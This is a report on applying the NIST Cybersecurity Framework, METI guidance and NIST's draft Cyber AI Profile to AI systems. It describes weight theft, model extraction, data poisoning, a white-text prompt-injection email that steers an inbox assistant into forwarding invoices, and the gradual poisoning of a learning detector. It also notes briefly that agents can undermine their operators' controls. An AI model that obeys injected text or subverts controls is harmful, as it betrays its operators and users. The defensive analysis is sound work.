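# Applying the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and METI cybersecurity guidelines to advanced AI systems

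## The two sets of guidance and what makes an AI system different to secure

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the cybersecurity guidelines of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) are government guidance that organisations use to manage the risk of attacks on their computer systems. Organisations that build or run advanced AI systems, the G7's term for the most capable models and the products around them, often name both when describing how they assess their security. Neither was originally written for AI. The CSF started as a framework for critical infrastructure, and METI wrote the first version of its management guidelines in 2015 for executives of Japanese companies in general.

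The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and standards. It cannot fine private companies that ignore its advice. METI's *Cybersecurity* explains that each Japanese ministry makes cybersecurity policy for its own field. METI's field is industry. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works alongside METI, co-writes the management guidelines, trains security staff for industry and publishes the manuals for METI's newer scheme for rating companies.

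These bodies publish advice. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) calls the CSF "voluntary guidance". It binds an organisation only when a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. Version 2.0 of the framework (NIST, 2024) allows organisations to take it up voluntarily or under government policies and mandates. Contracts probably spread it more widely than most people expect. One of the framework's entries calls for organisations to write security requirements into their agreements with suppliers, so a small AI company that sells to a bank may find CSF language in the contract even if it never chose the framework.

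The Japanese guidance is voluntary, but it may still matter in court and in government procurement. In the *Cybersecurity Management Guidelines for Japanese Enterprise Executives Ver. 3.0*, METI and IPA warn executives that they may owe damages if information leaks because their security arrangements did not suit the company's size and business. That liability comes from Japanese company law and the Civil Code, not the guidelines, but a shareholder who sues could cite the guidelines as a description of what a careful executive does. Manufacturers do not have to apply for JC-STAR, METI's label for internet-connected devices, but METI states that government procurement will require it.

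### The structure of CSF 2.0

CSF 2.0, which NIST published in February 2024, centres on a list of cybersecurity outcomes, which are results that an organisation wants to achieve, such as having backups that work. NIST sorts the outcomes into six Functions, which are divided into 22 Categories and then 106 Subcategories, each of which states one outcome. Each Subcategory has a code. For instance, PR.DS-11 covers backups and belongs to the Data Security Category (DS) of the Protect Function (PR). The numbering has gaps because NIST moved some entries of version 1.1 elsewhere and did not renumber the rest.

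| Function | The result in brief | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Leaders set strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk and oversee how well they work | 6 | 31 |
| Identify (ID) | The organisation knows its assets, its suppliers and its current risks | 3 | 21 |
| Protect (PR) | Safeguards such as access control, staff training and data security are in place | 5 | 22 |
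| Detect (DE) | Staff find and analyse possible attacks | 2 | 11 |
| Respond (RS) | Staff contain an incident, investigate it and notify those concerned | 4 | 13 |
| Recover (RC) | The organisation restores its systems and keeps people informed meanwhile | 2 | 8 |

Govern is the largest Function, with nearly a third of the entries, and ten of its 31 entries concern suppliers. NIST warns that the size and order of the Functions do not indicate their importance. It expects organisations to work on all six at once, by governing, identifying, protecting and detecting continuously and by keeping people and plans ready for response and recovery. The Functions also depend on each other. A company with no inventory of its servers, for example, cannot know which of them lack protection, and after a break-in it will struggle to work out what the intruder could reach.

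The list alone tells an organisation nothing about its own condition. For that, NIST provides Profiles. In an Organizational Profile a company records which outcomes it achieves now and to what extent (the Current Profile), which it aims for (the Target Profile), or both. NIST suggests a cycle of five steps:

1. Set the scope of the Profile and write down the assumptions behind it.
2. Gather what the Profile needs, such as existing policies, risk priorities and legal requirements.
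3. Fill in the Profile for the outcomes in scope.
4. Compare Current with Target and turn the gaps into a prioritised action plan.
5. Carry out the plan and update the Profile.

The scope in step 1 matters because a company can have any number of Profiles. An AI developer might have one for its offices and payroll and another, with far stricter targets, for the machines on which it trains models. If the developer then announces that it uses the CSF, an outsider cannot tell which Profile it means. A Community Profile gives organisations with a common sector, technology or threat a baseline for their own targets. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is intended to be a Community Profile for AI.

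The last component is a set of four Tiers, which describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. In dealing with suppliers, for example, a Tier 1 company is generally unaware of the risks they bring, while a Tier 2 company knows about the risks but does not act on them consistently. A Tier 3 company has written agreements with baseline requirements and monitors whether suppliers keep to them, and a Tier 4 company uses real-time or near-real-time information. NIST encourages moving up a Tier only when risks or mandates are greater, or when the reduction in risk is feasible and worth its cost, so a company can have good reasons to stay below Tier 4. Companies assess their own Tier, and NIST does not certify it.

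### Outcomes and controls

Many questions of AI security involve PR.AA-05, the Subcategory on "access permissions, entitlements, and authorizations", which determine who or what may open, change or run something. NIST wants an organisation to define these in a policy, to manage, enforce and review them, and to apply two principles. Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access that its task requires. Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone, for example by both requesting and approving a copy of a customer database.

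PR.AA-05 leaves nearly all the practical details to the organisation, including how often to review access permissions, what software should enforce the policy, and how many engineers may read a given file. A company of ten people might keep its permissions in the settings of a cloud account and review them every quarter, while a large AI developer might require two approvals and a physical security key for access to a trained model. Both could correctly record PR.AA-05 as achieved, because NIST wants organisations to manage access in proportion to the risk.

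The quarterly review and the security key are controls, which are specific safeguards that help to achieve an outcome. NIST keeps its controls in a separate catalogue, SP 800-53, and uses Informative References to map each Subcategory to the relevant standards and controls. The match is rarely one to one, and an organisation may need many controls for a single Subcategory. NIST describes the outcomes as "not a checklist of actions to perform", and there are no definite conditions for marking one as complete.

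The difference is clearest where guidance includes a number. In PR.AA-03, NIST asks only that an organisation authenticate its users, services and hardware. In its November 2026 guide for businesses without employees, which follows the same six Functions, NIST recommends passwords of at least 15 characters, according to @IT's *NIST推奨“強いパスワードの条件“とは？*. For software updates, PR.PS-02 has organisations maintain software "commensurate with risk". @IT's *パッチ適用は原則14日以内 IPA、SCS評価制度の関連ガイドを更新 ★3・★4の評価手続きを明確化* reports that IPA added a more specific rule to METI's rating scheme in October 2026: companies seeking a rating must in principle install fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days of release. An auditor can check the 14-day limit against a log, but must first agree with the company on what the risk is before checking whether maintenance is "commensurate with risk".

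The CSF is usable for AI because it names no specific technology, so developers can apply its outcomes to kinds of equipment and software that did not exist in February 2024. This openness also means that a developer's claim to follow the CSF is weak evidence of security unless the developer discloses its targets and the controls it uses to meet them.

### The METI documents

METI's guidance comes in several documents for different readers. The Cybersecurity Management Guidelines, which METI writes with IPA, give company executives three principles to recognise and ten directions to pass to whoever runs security. The 2019 Cyber/Physical Security Framework (CPSF) models supply-chain security by dividing connected industry into three layers and six elements. The SCS evaluation scheme uses star ratings to let companies compare their business partners' security, and applications will open in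 March 2027, according to Mynavi News' *IPA、企業のセキュリティ対策を評価する「SCS評価制度」の新ガイド公開* (2026). The AI Guidelines for Business, which METI issues with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, are for AI developers, providers and business users.

The NIST and METI guidance is less independent than it may seem. METI and IPA list the CSF among the frameworks related to the management guidelines, and in an April 2025 notice METI gave CSF 2.0 as one basis for the SCS evaluation criteria. In October 2026, METI also published a draft revision of the CPSF, the first since 2019, that reorganises it around the CSF's six Functions, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *経産省、産業向けサイバー対策の指針を7年ぶり改訂へ NIST CSF 2.0に合わせ6機能に再編*. The overlap saves work because the same evidence can serve both sets of guidance. But the Japanese documents may well share the CSF's gaps, so naming a second framework on a disclosure form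 should not count as independent confirmation.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and the term "super intelligence"

The CSF is easy to confuse with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. The AI RMF also consists of Functions, Categories and Subcategories, and both frameworks have a Function called Govern. The AI RMF's other three Functions are Map, Measure and Manage. NIST also has an older framework called simply the Risk Management Framework, which is a process for choosing and checking the controls of an information system.

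The AI RMF is about trustworthiness, which includes security as well as qualities such as safety, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness. Suppose that a bank's model turns down sound loan applicants from one district because the bank's past lending was skewed against that district. The bank may achieve every outcome in the CSF and still have this AI risk, even though there was no cybersecurity incident. If an outsider had tampered with the lending records to cause the same refusals, the bank would have both an AI risk and a cybersecurity incident. According to Megas and colleagues, the AI RMF addresses the responsible use of AI broadly and points to the CSF as one of the tools for the cybersecurity part.

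NIST states that the CSF's outcomes apply to all the information and communications technology an organisation uses, including artificial intelligence. But none of the 106 Subcategories mentions models, prompts or training data, so anyone applying them to AI has to work out what counts as an asset, an authorised user or an adverse event.

US documents from late 2026 often use "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". This is because an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use the new term in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The order gives the term the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and leaves earlier documents unchanged (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).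 An "SI system" in a new NIST paper therefore means the same as an "AI system" in CSF 2.0.

### What an AI system adds

An AI system runs on servers, networks and user accounts like any other, and an attacker who finds an unpatched server can exploit it whatever it runs. Much of the CSF therefore applies without change. The difficulties come from the parts that a payroll system or a web shop does not have. Security specialists classify harm to these parts, as to any others, by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when its users need it.

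The most valuable part of an AI system is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files that can be small enough to fit on a portable drive. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Whoever copies the files can run the model without the developer's account checks, usage limits or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The developer cannot keep the weights only in offline storage, because the machines that answer users' questions need them in memory. NIST has separate Subcategories for data at rest, in transit and in use. All three apply to weights, which are stored on disk, sent to the machines that run the model and used inside the chips.

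Training data, the examples a model learns from, shape its behaviour in ways that are very hard to trace afterwards. A reviewer comparing two versions of conventional software can see which lines of code changed, but one comparing two versions of a model's weights sees billions of slightly different numbers. Developers also gather much of the data from the open web, where anyone can publish.

A prompt is the text a model receives as input. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and often documents the system has retrieved to help with the answer. The model processes all of this as one stream. Database software can keep commands strictly separate from the data they operate on, but language models have no equally firm boundary, so a sentence on a retrieved web page can work as an instruction.

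Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent needs passwords or access tokens for its tools, so the security team must manage it as another account holder, and its operator cannot fully predict its behaviour. An agent can also undermine its operator's controls without instruction and without any outside attacker, whereas security teams usually assume that an incident starts with somebody who means harm or makes a mistake. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practices for such cases in late 2026.

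### Four attacks on AI systems

Weight theft, the copying of a model's weights without permission, is an attack on confidentiality. For example, an intruder might trick an engineer into revealing a cloud password and use it to download the files. The model keeps working as before, so the owner may not notice the theft.

Model extraction can give an attacker something close to a copy of the model without a break-in. The attacker queries the model many times through its ordinary interface and trains a second model on the answers. A rival of a company that sells a contract-review model could buy an account, submit 200,000 contracts and end up with a fair imitation. This is again an attack on confidentiality, but PR.AA-05 gives little help because the rival had permission to submit every contract. The company has to notice the pattern of use, which falls under Detect, when other customers may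 have honest reasons for heavy use.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change what a model learns. For example, an attacker might publish hundreds of web pages of sample code that all call the same malicious software package. A coding assistant that learns from those pages may later recommend the package to its users. Data poisoning is an attack on integrity, and it is difficult to handle because the tampering can happen months before the harm, on websites that the developer neither owns nor monitors.

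In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, an attacker could email a company whose staff let an AI assistant manage their inboxes, and include a line of white text on a white background instructing the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. This is primarily an attack on integrity, because the attacker changes what the system does. It can also compromise confidentiality if the assistant has permission to send mail, and availability if it has permission to delete files.

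None of these attacks mainly targets availability. Attackers have older ways to make a system unavailable, such as ransomware and floods of traffic, but they can also disrupt an AI system by sending requests that use a great deal of the operator's computing time.

The Subcategory PR.AA-05 does not mention AI, but its least-privilege requirement helps in the inbox example. An assistant that only summarises mail should have no right to send any, so the hidden line would achieve very little. But many users want an assistant that sends mail. Once the operator has granted that right for a good reason, the attacker can use it, and the access checks raise no alarm because the assistant is using its own account within its own permissions. The company's Profile can therefore accurately show PR.AA-05 as achieved even while the assistant is sending invoices out of the company.

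## NIST's draft profile of the Cybersecurity Framework for AI

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) is meant to save organisations some of the work of applying the CSF's Subcategories to AI. The only version so far is a preliminary draft dated 16 December 2025, which NIST published to show the project's direction and collect comments.

The project grew out of feedback from security staff. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* says that chief information security officers were fully occupied with current operations and could benefit from prioritisation. People also advised NIST to build on existing frameworks and identify what is new. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and ran three working sessions in August and September. More than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest by the time NIST announced the draft.

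In the draft Profile, Megas and colleagues assume that the reader's organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and they add only what AI changes. The Profile therefore does not explain basic tasks such as listing the organisation's servers.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues divide AI cybersecurity into three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems and the data, suppliers and machine-learning infrastructure behind them. Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, for example to pick out the real threats from a large volume of alerts. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for instance to fake an executive's voice or to write malware that antivirus software does not recognise. Weight theft, model extraction, data poisoning and prompt injection belong mainly under Secure.

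The three areas overlap. Suppose a bank buys an AI tool to screen its network alerts. The purchase falls under Defend, but the tool is also an AI system that an attacker can deceive, so the bank needs the advice under Secure as well. Thwart would apply even if the bank owned no AI, because criminals could still send it AI-written emails. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three.

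Thwart, the least familiar of the three as a heading in security guidance, deals with AI-enabled attacks. Megas and colleagues argue that AI makes attacks faster, larger in scale and easier to launch, and lets attackers adapt them as they go. They describe agents that carry out successive phases of an attack on their own, from mapping a network to stealing passwords and collecting data. They also expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better. Most of the defences they propose are ones that organisations should already have had.

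### What an entry contains

The core of the draft is a set of six tables, one for each Function, with a row for each Subcategory. Each row quotes the outcome from the CSF and gives general considerations that apply to more than one Focus Area. It then has a cell for each area, with a proposed priority, sample considerations and references to existing guidance. The references include MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. Cells under Defend can also list opportunities, meaning ways AI might help achieve the outcome.

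The priorities run from 1 to 3:

- 1 is High Priority. These Subcategories are the most critical for the Focus Area, and an organisation should typically address them first.
- 2 is Moderate Priority. These come next.
- 3 is Foundational Priority. These are generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues add that "Foundational" does not mean low.

Megas and colleagues call the rating "a subjective exercise" that draws on field observations and expert opinion, and they expect organisations to adjust the priorities to suit their own needs. NIST did not calculate the numbers from incident data or losses, and the numbers do not measure how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

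### Six entries from the draft

The entries below come from the Govern, Identify and Protect functions. They cover questions that any organisation with an AI system will face early, including who is responsible for it, where it came from and what it may log in to.

| Subcategory | General outcome, in brief | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 | Everyone knows and keeps to their cybersecurity role and authority | 3 | 1 | 2 |
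| GV.SC-01 | A programme for supply-chain risk exists and those concerned have agreed to it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GV.SC-08 | Suppliers take part in planning for incidents, response and recovery | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ID.AM-02 | The organisation keeps inventories of its software, services and systems | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.AM-03 | The organisation keeps a map of its authorised network traffic and data flows | 1 | 2 | 2 |
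| PR.AA-01 | The organisation manages the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For GV.RR-02, the general consideration is that an organisation makes a person responsible for what an AI system does. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds, somebody at the shop has to answer for the wrong ones. Under Defend the priority is 1, and Megas and colleagues give automated blocking as the example. A defensive tool that mistakes a hospital's own devices for an intruder could disconnect them within seconds, before anybody has worked out who is allowed to overrule it, which is a good reason for the high priority. The refund agent can also act faster than its owner can react, so it is harder to see why the same Subcategory gets only a 3 under Secure, where the consideration is that organisations decide who is accountable for autonomous systems.

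The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) include a row for PR.AA-01, which concerns accounts and passwords. NIST advises giving each AI system its own traceable identity. If an assistant deletes a folder through an employee's account, the log will show that the employee deleted it. If the assistant has its own account, an investigator can tell its actions from the employee's, and the company can cut it off without locking out the employee. Secure and Thwart both have a 1. Secure has it because AI systems are a new kind of account holder to manage. For Thwart, NIST identifies no new practice and gives the 1 because AI will make it easier for attackers to obtain ordinary credentials. Defend has a 2, and NIST suggests that AI could flag unusual logins that older rules would miss.

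ID.AM-03 has probably the most concrete advice of the six. In the CSF it calls for a map of authorised network traffic. For AI, Megas and colleagues want the organisation to sort traffic into four groups: staff, conventional automated processes, AI tools, and external traffic. They admit that it is hard to tell whether external traffic comes from a person or a bot. They also recommend watching connections to model registries and dataset sources, where developers download ready-made models and data, because an attacker may plant a tampered file there. The priority is 1 under Secure, because without the map nobody would notice an agent contacting an unfamiliar server. It is 2 under Defend and Thwart, where the map still helps as a record of normal traffic.

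The outcome ID.AM-02 is an inventory of software, an old requirement that AI makes harder to meet. Suppliers increasingly add AI to products that customers already own, so a payroll program may acquire a chatbot in a routine update. Megas and colleagues give the Secure cell a 2 for this reason, although they consider the method of keeping an inventory unchanged. They are more specific in the Defend cell, where they write that the inventory should include models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. It would have been sensible to put that list under Secure too, because a company needs to know the permissions of its sales agent as much as those of its security agent.

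GV.SC-01 is the only one of the six with the same priority throughout. AI mainly adds concerns about data. Under Secure, the origin of data should count as heavily as the origin of software and hardware, and "data" includes both what a model learns from and what it receives in use. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues describe an attack on a detection model that keeps learning from daily activity. The attacker finds out what triggers the alarm and triggers it repeatedly without harming the network. Staff find nothing wrong each time, and the model gradually learns to treat this behaviour as harmless. The attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack without triggering the alarm. They suggest switching off learning during operation or validating the data first. Both options have drawbacks. For example, a detector that no longer learns will fall behind new attacks.

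The priorities for GV.SC-08, which brings suppliers into incident planning, look inconsistent. The Subcategory has a priority of 2 under Secure, where the profile explains that the method of working with suppliers stays the same but remains important. It has only a 3 under Defend, even though the advice there is the most specific to AI, which is to include suppliers of models and data in plans for adversarial attacks and data poisoning. It has a 2 under Thwart on the grounds that organisations increasingly get AI-based defences from outside suppliers, but that is a reason to prioritise it under Defend.

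### How the priorities are distributed

The 31 Subcategories of Govern account for 93 cells. The last column below counts the cells in which Megas and colleagues write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means they found nothing specific to AI.

| Focus Area | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 6 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
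| Defend | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Thwart | 3 | 10 | 18 | 22 |

Within Govern, Defend has the most 1s and Thwart has by far the fewest. The three 1s under Thwart concern how much risk to tolerate (GV.RM-02), what resources to provide (GV.RR-03) and how to staff and train the team (GV.RR-04). A company's board oversees security in much the same way whether or not the attacker uses AI, so the low count for Thwart does not mean that NIST considers AI-enabled attacks a minor threat. Govern is mainly about policy and oversight, and the balance may well be different in the more technical Functions.

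GV.RR-04, which covers cybersecurity in human resources, also has one of the sharpest contrasts, with a 1 under Secure and Thwart but a 3 under Defend. Secure has a 1 because staff need to know when a model is likely to make mistakes and what to do then, and Thwart has a 1 because faster attacks may require more people and more training. Megas and colleagues identify nothing new for Defend. One might have expected a 1 here too, since analysts who rely on an AI tool to rank their alerts especially need to know its weaknesses.

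In 21 of the 31 rows, the priority differs between areas, and the draft contains no rule for combining the three priorities. An organisation that took the most urgent one in each row would have 13 Subcategories at priority 1, 12 at priority 2 and 6 at priority 3. Over 40 per cent of the Function would then be at the top level, so a small security team would still have to decide where to start.

The draft also separates priority from novelty. GV.SC-07, on monitoring supplier risks, has a 1 under Secure even though standard practices apply, because those practices matter more than before. Megas and colleagues promise a rationale wherever they combine the statement that standard practices apply with a 1 or a 2, but at least three Govern cells have a 2 and no rationale (GV.RR-03 under Secure, GV.OC-02 and GV.PO-02 under Thwart). In 13 of the 31 Thwart cells, the only entry for references is a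 note that AI-specific ones are pending.

### What counts as an AI system

Megas and colleagues decline to define AI and use "AI systems" to mean "any systems that are using AI capabilities". Their examples include large language models and agents, as well as search engines, recommendation systems, expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human specialists) and software for scheduling or load balancing. The techniques they list include regression, fuzzy logic and A* search, a method from the 1960s for finding the shortest route.

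This breadth is useful because attackers can poison the data used by a simple fraud-detection model as well as the data used by a chatbot, and a profile restricted to generative AI would leave the fraud model out. It also prevents a supplier from avoiding a customer's questions by insisting that its product is only "analytics", and the text should stay current for longer because NIST does not have to amend the definition whenever developers invent a new kind of model.

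The profile's broad scope means that much of its advice fits only some of the systems it covers. The general consideration for GV.OC-05 includes the sentence "AI output is unpredictable". That is fair for a language model, but a route planner that uses A* search will normally return the same route for the same map. It has no training data or prompts, so data poisoning and prompt injection do not apply to it. A hospital that follows the broad scope would have to check its appointment scheduler against the tables and write down why most considerations do not apply. Megas and colleagues say they will highlight considerations for particular types of AI, and NIST's planned control overlays are split by type of use.

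The draft's priorities can be too low for developers of the most capable models, because the same priorities apply to them and to a restaurant that forecasts how many customers will come on Friday. For example, a hardware inventory (ID.AM-01) has a priority of 3 under Secure, with no AI-specific consideration, which is reasonable for the restaurant. But a developer whose model weights are in the memory of thousands of chips cannot protect the weights without knowing where every machine is, and ought to treat this outcome as a 1. The draft permits that change, but an executive who reads only the number will not see the need for it.

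### The January workshop and the comments

NIST held a workshop on the draft on 14 January 2026 and accepted written comments until 30 January. According to its project overview, NIST received 144 submissions containing more than 1,400 comments, over half of which were technical comments on the considerations for particular Subcategories. Support for the project was broad. For example, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, two initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, backed the creation of the Profile in their submission.

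*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists governance, the stability of the Profile over time, the attack surfaces of AI, consistent terminology and practical resources among the main themes. According to a NIST blog post, participants asked for more examples with agents, which they thought might need special treatment in all three Focus Areas. They had trouble testing AI systems and discussed performance metrics, certification and benchmarks that might help. They thought human review of AI used in cybersecurity was still critical, and left open who should be accountable for the results.

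Participants did not want overly specific guidelines, because these would soon be out of date. They also wanted use cases, illustrative examples and help with implementation, particularly for smaller organisations and those overwhelmed by AI adoption. Both requests are reasonable, but one document can hardly satisfy them equally. General wording keeps a Profile valid for longer but leaves small companies unsure how to apply it.

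### NIST's proposals of spring 2026

NIST answered in three online working sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026. Before the sessions, it circulated papers that gave several options for most disputed points and marked the one it preferred. These are proposals that NIST can still change.

The biggest proposal concerns the priorities. Commenters found them unclear and asked how NIST had chosen them, what the levels meant, and why one Subcategory could have different numbers in different areas. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session gives four options: keeping three levels with better definitions, adding a fourth level for things that must come first, replacing the priorities with a scale of how far AI changes the usual practice, or dropping the priorities, which NIST prefers.

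NIST has several reasons not to set priorities in the profile. A hospital, a retailer and a power company have different priorities, and NIST cannot anticipate them all. An organisation that also uses a sector's Community Profile might face two conflicting scales, and two companies in one sector might resolve the conflict differently and lose their common language. Priorities for AI could also become outdated quickly. NIST also worries that a security manager may have trouble getting money for an outcome it has rated 3, even if that outcome is critical at the manager's company. There is precedent in NIST's Profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services, which have no priorities.

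The case against dropping the priority numbers is that security chiefs could benefit from prioritisation, as NIST noted when it described the project's origins. When it released the draft, NIST promised that the final Profile would suggest key actions to prioritise. Without the numbers, readers will have 318 cells, three in each of 106 rows, and no indication of where to begin. Large organisations with staff to draw up their own ranking can cope with that best.

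NIST is probably right about the present numbers. The entries for GV.RR-02 and GV.SC-08 suggest that it did not apply a consistent standard, and a precise-looking number with no method behind it can mislead. But the scale for rating how far AI changes the practice deserved more support than it got. NIST knows little about how urgent an outcome is at a particular company, but it is well placed to judge whether AI requires the company to do anything differently. A busy reader could use that judgment to skip most of the table. The mock-up in NIST's April slides probably weakened support for the scale, because it rates the Thwart cell of PR.AA-01 "Substantial", the highest of the three levels, even though standard practices apply according to the cell's text. The labels were presumably placeholders.

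NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters objected that nobody knows which practices are standard, and that in regulated industries the phrase could seem to add a second set of requirements. Some thought it hid real differences, since language models face prompt attacks and weight theft. NIST prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is more candid because it describes what NIST found. NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase is less cautious, because it still states that the existing programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. NIST's alternative definition instead reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, integrations and outputs.

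Failing to identify a problem is not the same as finding that there is none, and NIST was still reviewing the literature when it published the draft. For example, NIST writes that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other data in cold storage. This is true of a file on a disk, but disk encryption does not protect weights while they are in use, so the example does not apply to weight security in general.

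The session on 5 May covered agents and zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. Zero trust is relevant to agents because an agent that has read a malicious web page is an insider with a valid account, and a network that trusts insiders has little protection against it.

The last session dealt with roles, suppliers and formats. Commenters wanted the Profile to distinguish organisations that develop AI from those that deploy or use it. The preferred option in NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for that session is to add a list of four roles from the AI RMF: developers, deployers, governance (the board and senior management) and end users. NIST could then attach roles to each Subcategory, and a company could show an auditor that somebody is responsible for every activity. NIST acknowledges that job titles vary widely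 and that fixed assignments could make the Profile rigid. Even so, adding roles would be an improvement. In the present draft, the same entry on understanding how a model makes decisions applies to a bank that rents the model and to the company that trained it, although only the company that trained it can find out.

NIST proposes covering suppliers in a separate section on the AI supply chain. It also has to decide how to treat AI bills of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so customers can check whether a flaw in one component affects them. An AI version would also cover models and data. Some commenters thought it necessary for audits, while others wanted NIST to leave it out because the standards and tools are immature. NIST prefers to treat it as an addition to existing software bills of materials and to publish a minimum set of fields. Its paper lists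 fourteen candidate fields, including the model's version and provider, the sources of its training data, the datasets used to fine-tune it, a cryptographic signature, the system prompts and the document collections the system retrieves information from.

Such a list would help with the supply-chain entries discussed above. If researchers found that someone had poisoned a public dataset, a customer could look up whether its model was trained on it. Suppliers are likely to resist disclosing some of the fields, because system prompts can contain trade secrets and an attacker who has one can plan an injection around it. NIST acknowledges that the work might distract from the Profile's purpose.

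In response to the request for a more usable format, NIST plans to publish an Excel workbook alongside the PDF. One sheet will combine the Focus Areas, and each Focus Area will also have its own sheet, so a company concerned only with Secure can hide the rest. NIST intends to release the workbook with the final version of the profile.

### Status in November 2026

On 14 November 2026, NIST's project web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The page offered the preliminary draft and the earlier concept paper, but no initial public draft. The page's new name follows the federal switch to "super intelligence", but the draft keeps its old title, so anyone looking for a newer version should search for both names.

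When NIST released the draft in December 2025, it planned to publish the initial public draft in 2026. The roadmap then lists a third workshop, possibly a second public draft, and the final Profile. Stakeholders had asked NIST not to go quiet for months after a workshop, as it usually does, and Katerina Megas told MeriTalk that NIST hoped to hold community meetings every few weeks or every month. The spring sessions were a step toward more regular meetings. In August NIST published a report on each of the two workshops, but neither report replaces the draft. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers the first workshop, and the other report covers the January workshop.

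An organisation can use the draft now if it treats the text as provisional. The considerations are safer to adopt than the priorities, because NIST intends to keep and extend them. An organisation that copies the priorities into its own Target Profile should record its own reason for each one, in case NIST withdraws its numbers.

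## From desired outcomes to specific controls

To choose specific safeguards, an organisation can turn to NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, and to the documents that narrow it down to a workable set. Neither the CSF nor NIST's draft profile of it for AI specifies which safeguards to install. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their information systems, while private companies can adopt as much of it as they like.

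### The control catalogue and its baselines

SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as Access Control (AC) and Configuration Management (CM). Each control states a requirement, followed by a discussion that explains it. An enhancement strengthens a control and has its own number in brackets. For instance, AC-6 requires least privilege, and AC-6(7) adds a regular review of who holds which privileges. Many controls also have blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for the organisation to fill in. One blank in AC-6(7) is the frequency of the review, which a company might set at every 30 days.

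Very few organisations need the whole catalogue, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, offers starting sets of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The impact level depends on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. A restaurant's online menu might be low, an insurer's customer files moderate, and a hospital's system for drug doses high. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so a company that rates its AI agent as low-impact starts without a least-privilege requirement.

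A company that begins with a CSF Subcategory can get to a testable control in five steps:

1. Look up the controls that NIST's Informative References list for the Subcategory.
2. Rate the system's impact and take the matching baseline.
3. Apply an overlay, if NIST or an industry group has written one for this kind of system.
4. Fill in the parameters.
5. Check that the control works and keep the evidence.

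For the last step, NIST's SP 800-53A gives assessment procedures that combine examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanism. Testing matters most for access to AI systems, because a policy can forbid something that the software still allows. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), a NIST draft, describes how to find testable controls in the catalogue that share a defensive purpose, so that an organisation can monitor them continuously and not only at audits.

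### Control overlays for AI

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay developers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set parameter values. One overlay covers industrial control systems. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a guide for federal technologists, says that people who manage IT in laboratories or factories probably need to apply overlays. An automatic screen lock, for example, is sensible in an office, but in a factory it could keep an operator from stopping a conveyor belt.

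NIST began its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project with a concept paper in August 2025. It plans to cover the project's five use cases in four reports and to give the overview and method in a fifth (IR 8605).

| Use case | Example | Planned report |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Screening job applications or judging credit risk | IR 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | A language model that drafts text for staff | IR 8605B |
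| Security controls for AI developers | Protecting weights and training data during development | IR 8605C |
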